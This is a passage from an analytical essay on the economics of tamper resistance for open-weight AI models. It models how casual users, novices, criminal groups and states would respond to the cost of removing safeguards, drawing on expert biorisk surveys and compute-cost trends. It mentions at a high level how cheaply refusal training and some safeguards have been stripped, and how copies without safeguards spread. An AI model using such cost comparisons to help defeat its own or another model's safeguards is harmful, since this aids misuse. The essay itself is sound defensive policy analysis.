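where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average harm from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how common it is for novices to spend that long. The integral averages the chance of success over all the novices.

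A safeguard shifts the curve, so a novice needs longer to reach the same chance of success. To measure the shift, the developer pays testers to get harmful requests answered and records how long it takes them. A separate test estimates how much time novices would lose to account bans. The assistant's contribution to risk is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk without the assistant.

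The paper's printed formula for the risk without the assistant appears to contain a mistake. It uses the success curve for an assistant with no safeguards, although the paper defines a different curve for novices who have no assistant. The printed formula would therefore compare a protected assistant with an unprotected one, so the protected assistant could never add any risk.

The model also uses a fixed number of attempts a year. It can represent novices who run out of time before they succeed, but not people who never start because they hear that an assistant is well protected. It may therefore understate deterrence.

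### Adding the attacker's other routes

Tampering takes time once, at the start, so it delays the whole curve by a fixed amount s. An attacker with t weeks can then choose the best of three routes:

chance of success = highest of: tampered model after t − s weeks, alternative model after t weeks, no AI after t weeks

This replaces p(t) in the formula for risk. The rest of the model stays the same.

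Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year to cause some large-scale harm. Sixty attempts last 4 weeks, 30 last 12 weeks and 10 last 40 weeks. Each week of work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success with the tampered model, 0.7 points with a weaker model that needs no tampering, and 0.2 points without AI. All these values are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Time needed for tampering | Successes a year if the weaker model is available | Successes a year if it isn't |
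|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 weeks | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| 12 weeks | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Tampering is impossible | 7.0 | 2.0 |

If tampering takes 3 weeks, novices with only 4 weeks do better with the weaker model, which gives them a 2.8% chance instead of 1%. Those with 12 or 40 weeks still tamper. If tampering takes 12 weeks, even the most patient novices gain nothing by it, so a stronger safeguard would prevent further harm only if the weaker model were unavailable.

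Patient attackers make up a larger share of those who succeed when a safeguard is in place. The ten longest attempts produce 4 of the 10 successes with no safeguard, and 3.7 of the 7 with a three-week safeguard and no weaker model. A safeguard that stops most people may therefore prevent a much smaller share of the harm.

The estimated risk a release adds also depends on what it is compared with. With a three-week safeguard, the strong model leads to 6.1 more successes a year than there would be without AI, but only 1.1 more than if attackers already had the weaker model. Clymer and colleagues subtract the existing level of risk, which for an open model should include the risk from whatever attackers can already download.

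Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, which doesn't hold for open weights. Once one attacker posts a stripped copy, s falls to almost nothing for everyone else. In the example, successes would return to 10 a year.

They also rely on the developer to repair weaknesses. In one of their simulations, someone publishes a method that defeats all of a hosted assistant's safeguards. Risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit because novices need time to start using the method. The developer has promised to fix such problems within one month. An open model would give defenders a similar delay, but its developer couldn't use the time to repair copies people had already downloaded. Defenders would have to protect the possible targets instead.

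### What experts have been asked

Experts have estimated how much AI adds to some of the worst risks, but not how attackers would respond to costlier tampering. The largest survey on biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

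The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also took certain precautions. By these estimates, the precautions would remove about 90% of the added risk.

However, the survey's 0.4% forecast assumed that the leading models would have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and that companies making DNA to order would have to screen their customers and orders. Under a closed-weights rule, developers can't release the leading models, so the forecast doesn't measure the effect of making open models hard to tamper with. None of the reported questions covered whether attackers would switch to other models. Experts may have expected attackers to get little from older open models, or they may have relied on DNA screening, which works whichever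 model the attacker uses.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates a similar risk in four parts: how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti considers a future AI that enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps plan the attack. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, before any safeguards. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave lower median estimates, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

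In this scenario, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but hardly any of them would attack. Righetti assumes one attack in five starts an epidemic, so the estimates imply roughly one attack every 130 years without the AI and one every 20 years with it.

This model could represent tamper resistance as a smaller number of newly capable people. If tamper resistance stopped half of them, the yearly risk would fall from 1.0% to about 0.6%. But this assumes that would-be attackers are as easy to stop as everyone else. The few people willing to start an epidemic are probably more persistent than the average science graduate, so the real reduction in risk would be smaller.

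*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the top hacking operations of capable states. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one kind of attack, and language models standing in for experts did the same at larger scale. By these estimates, AI of the time increased the expected harm from seven of the nine kinds, but it did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

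That result is evidence against assuming that only novices benefit from an unprotected model, but it is little help in predicting who would stop using one. Deterrence changes the number of attackers, and the human experts disagreed much more about quantities like that than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### How long a $10,000 barrier lasts

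Computing gets cheaper, so a safeguard that is expensive to defeat today may be cheap to defeat in a few years. The essay that priced the longest laboratory attack at about $200 includes a calculation of what this means for a developer who wants the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years:

cost needed today = $10,000 × (yearly fall in cost)³

The estimate assumes that computer hardware performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year and that better training methods cut the computing needed threefold a year. Together, these reduce the cost of achieving the same result by a factor of 4.2 each year.

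Estimates of progress in training methods have since risen. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then measured how much ability rises with computing power among models trained in the same way, and attributed the remaining gains to better methods and data. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year.

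| What gets cheaper | Yearly fall | Fall over three years | Cost needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold | $27,000 |
| Hardware and training methods, older estimate | 4.2-fold | 74-fold | $740,000 |
| Hardware and training methods, newer estimate | 8.4-fold | 590-fold | $5.9 million |

The lowest figure is more than 130 times the cost of the $200 attack. Epoch AI, a research group, has a newer estimate that hardware performance per dollar grows by 49% a year. Using that rate would raise the figures in the first and last rows to about $33,000 and $7.1 million.

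The estimate of how fast training methods improve is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, depending on which family of models they use to measure the effect of computing power. If hardware also improves 1.4-fold a year, the cost needed today could be anywhere from $27,000 to $3.4 billion.

Gains in training efficiency may also fail to carry over to tampering. The sixfold estimate is for the drop in computing needed to build a new, equally capable model, and part of that drop comes from choosing a better design. Someone who tampers with an existing model has to keep its design, so each token takes as much computing to process as before. Better retraining methods could still reduce the computing needed, but nobody has measured how quickly those methods improve.

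Tampering also takes far less computing than training a leading model, and small jobs seem to have gained less from better algorithms. An earlier estimate put the gain in language models' training efficiency at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more computing they needed. They could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the rest came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger, chiefly the move to the design that nearly all language models now use.

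A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with the older hardware estimate, this means costs fall 2.1-fold a year, so defeating a safeguard would need to cost about $93,000 today. That figure is probably a better guide for tampering than $5.9 million, though it still comes from experiments on training new models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests that a long shortage of computing power might lead developers to find methods that work better in small runs. Such methods would also help people who tamper with open models.

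Hardware savings don't always reach people who rent chips by the hour. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. At those prices, the 34 chip-hours used in the longest laboratory attack would have cost $46 at the start of the period and $54 at the end. Prices for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour. These are advertised prices, and the mix of chips on offer changed over the period.

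The cost of tampering may also drop suddenly rather than follow a smooth trend. The reported strength of the TAR safeguard collapsed when another team ran the same attacks more often, not because computing got cheaper. A developer who leaves a margin for three years of falling computing prices could still lose all of it in a day.

Falling training costs matter more for the attacker's alternatives. If the cost of training a $10 million model falls 4.2-fold a year, an attacker could build an equivalent for about $135,000 after three years. The attacker would then have no financial reason to spend more than that on defeating the original's safeguards. At 8.4-fold a year, the limit would be about $17,000.

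In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about efforts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. In that framework, the cost of reproducing an ability falls after someone first demonstrates it, so more people find it worth acquiring over time, even if policy stays the same. Measures that raise the cost change the decisions of people who are nearly indifferent about acquiring the ability, and they delay its spread for a limited time.

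### Four tiers at three prices

We can use the theory of switching points to compare how the four tiers of attacker would respond to tampering costs of $200, $10,000 and $700,000. The lowest is the estimated cost of the longest laboratory attack. The highest is roughly what tampering would need to cost today to stay above $10,000 for three years under the older estimate of progress. Each figure covers all the costs of tampering, including computing, data and hired help.

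No one has measured what attackers gain from a tampered model, so every figure in the next table is an assumption. "Gain" means what the attacker expects to get from the project, minus all expenses except the cost of tampering. It includes a monetary value for satisfaction and ideological aims.

| Attacker and project | Gain with the tampered model | Gain with a comparable model | Gain without AI | Most they can spend on tampering |
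|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user, one evening | $100 | $90 | Nothing | $100 |
| Lone novice, one serious attack | $50,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Criminal group, a year of fraud | $600,000 | $540,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| State, one programme | $100 million | $90 million | $60 million | $50 million |

The comparable model has no safeguards, costs nothing to obtain and gives the attacker 90% of the gain. Clymer and colleagues use $30,000 as the upper limit for a novice's funds. The novice's spending limit here is a quarter of that, $7,500, assuming the rest of the attack uses the remainder. Nobody has yet posted a copy of the protected model with its safeguards removed.

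The attacker takes whichever affordable route leaves the largest gain. The answers below therefore depend on the assumptions above.

| Attacker | Comparable model available? | Tampering costs $200 | $10,000 | $700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Yes | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Casual user | No | Gives up | Gives up | Gives up |
| Lone novice | Yes | Pays | Switches | Switches |
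| Lone novice | No | Pays | Works without AI | Works without AI |
| Criminal group | Yes | Pays | Pays | Switches |
| Criminal group | No | Pays | Pays | Works without AI |
| State | Yes | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| State | No | Pays | Pays | Pays |

**Casual users.** A safeguard that costs $200 to remove stops casual users from tampering as well as one that costs $700,000. When a comparable model is available, any cost above $10 is enough. Removing ordinary refusal training takes less than $10 of computing, but inconvenience can make up the difference.

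The small obstacle makes the user give up only if no other model will do, and this is the only case of full deterrence in the table. Otherwise, the user switches models and loses a tenth of the enjoyment, and whoever they meant to harass is hardly any safer.

**Lone novices.** The middle price, $10,000, matters most for this tier because novices readily pay $200 but can't afford $10,000. If no comparable model exists, they have to work without AI, and their expected gain falls from nearly $50,000 to $5,000. This is the largest percentage loss among the attackers in the table who still go ahead.

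If a comparable model is available, the novice loses only about a tenth of the gain under the same safeguard, and the switching point is $5,000. In this example, all the benefit against novices comes from a cost increase of between $5,000 and $7,500, depending on whether a comparable model exists. Real novices vary in budget and skill, so the benefit would spread over a wider range.

**Criminal groups.** The criminal group can spread the cost over many frauds. If its $600,000 comes from 200 frauds, a $10,000 safeguard adds $50 to the cost of each, and the group earns $300 more per fraud with the tampered model than with the comparable one.

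Twelve groups like this one could also split a $700,000 bill, pay about $58,000 each and still do slightly better than with the comparable model. They would have to trust one another, but one group could instead do the work and sell access to the rest.

**States.** The state's switching point is $10 million if a comparable model is available and $40 million if not. Developers would have to make tampering 50,000 times as expensive as the $200 attack to reach even the lower figure. A state that found tampering too expensive could also train its own model or steal one. Tamper resistance may still slow a state down or occupy its skilled staff, but cost alone is unlikely to determine what it does.

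### Which assumption changes the answer most

The second table has 24 answers. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them the pattern depends on.

| Change in assumption | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| Someone posts a stripped copy that anyone can use | 24 |
| The comparable model is just as good as the tampered one | 6 |
| Working without AI loses money for everyone | 3 |
| Every gain is ten times smaller | 1 |
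| Every spending limit is ten times higher | 1 |
| Every gain is ten times larger | 0 |
| The comparable model gives half the gain instead of 90% | 0 |

Once a copy of the protected model is available without its safeguards, the estimates change for every tier of attacker, because nobody needs to pay for tampering, switch to another model or give up. Whether such a copy is available matters far more than how rich or motivated the attackers are.

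If a comparable model were just as good, nobody would pay even $200, so every attacker with access to it would switch. By contrast, six answers already depend on whether a comparable model exists at all: all three for casual users, two for lone novices and one for criminal groups.

If AI becomes so important to a crime that committing it without AI loses money, the novice gives up when tampering costs $10,000 and the criminal group gives up when it costs $700,000. Tamper resistance would then stop attacks instead of making them less effective. Such dependence on AI seems more plausible for a technically difficult attack than for fraud, which criminals already committed successfully before language models.

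The dollar amounts are the least certain figures in the exercise, but a tenfold error in all the gains would change at most one answer. The tiers differ so much in resources, and the three prices differ so much from one another, that attackers would stop paying in much the same order. The exact switching points would move a great deal, however, so a developer can't use the table to decide whether to aim for $5,000 or $50,000.

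Counting attackers' choices also ignores how much harm each choice does. If the comparable model gave attackers 50% of the gain instead of 90%, they would make the same choices, but the novice who switched would expect $25,000 instead of $45,000. The gap between the protected model and its best substitute can therefore matter a lot to victims even when it doesn't change attackers' choices.

### When the laboratory costs more than the model

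A biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Anyone who can pay for a laboratory may also be able to pay $10,000 for tampering, while people who can't afford $10,000 may never get far enough to need the model.

Suppose the physical part of an attack costs $50,000, an illustrative figure. A safeguard that adds $10,000 to the cost of tampering then stops people who have between $50,000 and $60,000 to spend. Those with less, including the novice with under $30,000, could not have carried out the attack anyway, and those with more can pay for both. If the physical part cost only $5,000, the safeguard would stop people with between $5,000 and $15,000, who are probably much more numerous.

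A capable model could lower the laboratory cost by helping an attacker avoid mistakes, which would widen the group that a safeguard might stop. Experts most fear this kind of danger, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of non-experts making influenza with AI assistance. The value of tamper resistance therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps in the laboratory.

The nonprofit Active Site tested this in a trial described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory materials and eight weeks to complete three basic tasks related to making a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed, so in effect it got some of the benefits of tampering without having to do the tampering.

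The models didn't measurably help. About five participants with internet access alone (6.6%) completed all three tasks, compared with about four who also had the models (5.2%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. It also had no group with fully protected models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing safeguards.

The results surprised the 77 forecasters and experts whom Parry and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Their median forecast for the group with language models was 27%, and virologists expected 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, while nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

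They did expect models to become more useful: their median forecast was that if the trial were repeated, 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, they would put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. Experts have underestimated the pace of AI before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

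While practical skill remains a barrier, making DNA and other specialised supplies harder to obtain may protect people better than adding another $10,000 to the cost of tampering. Sytsma argues that these supplies may stay scarce and controllable after the models no longer are. Screening DNA orders affects attackers whether they paid to tamper, switched to another model or downloaded a copy that someone else had stripped of its safeguards.
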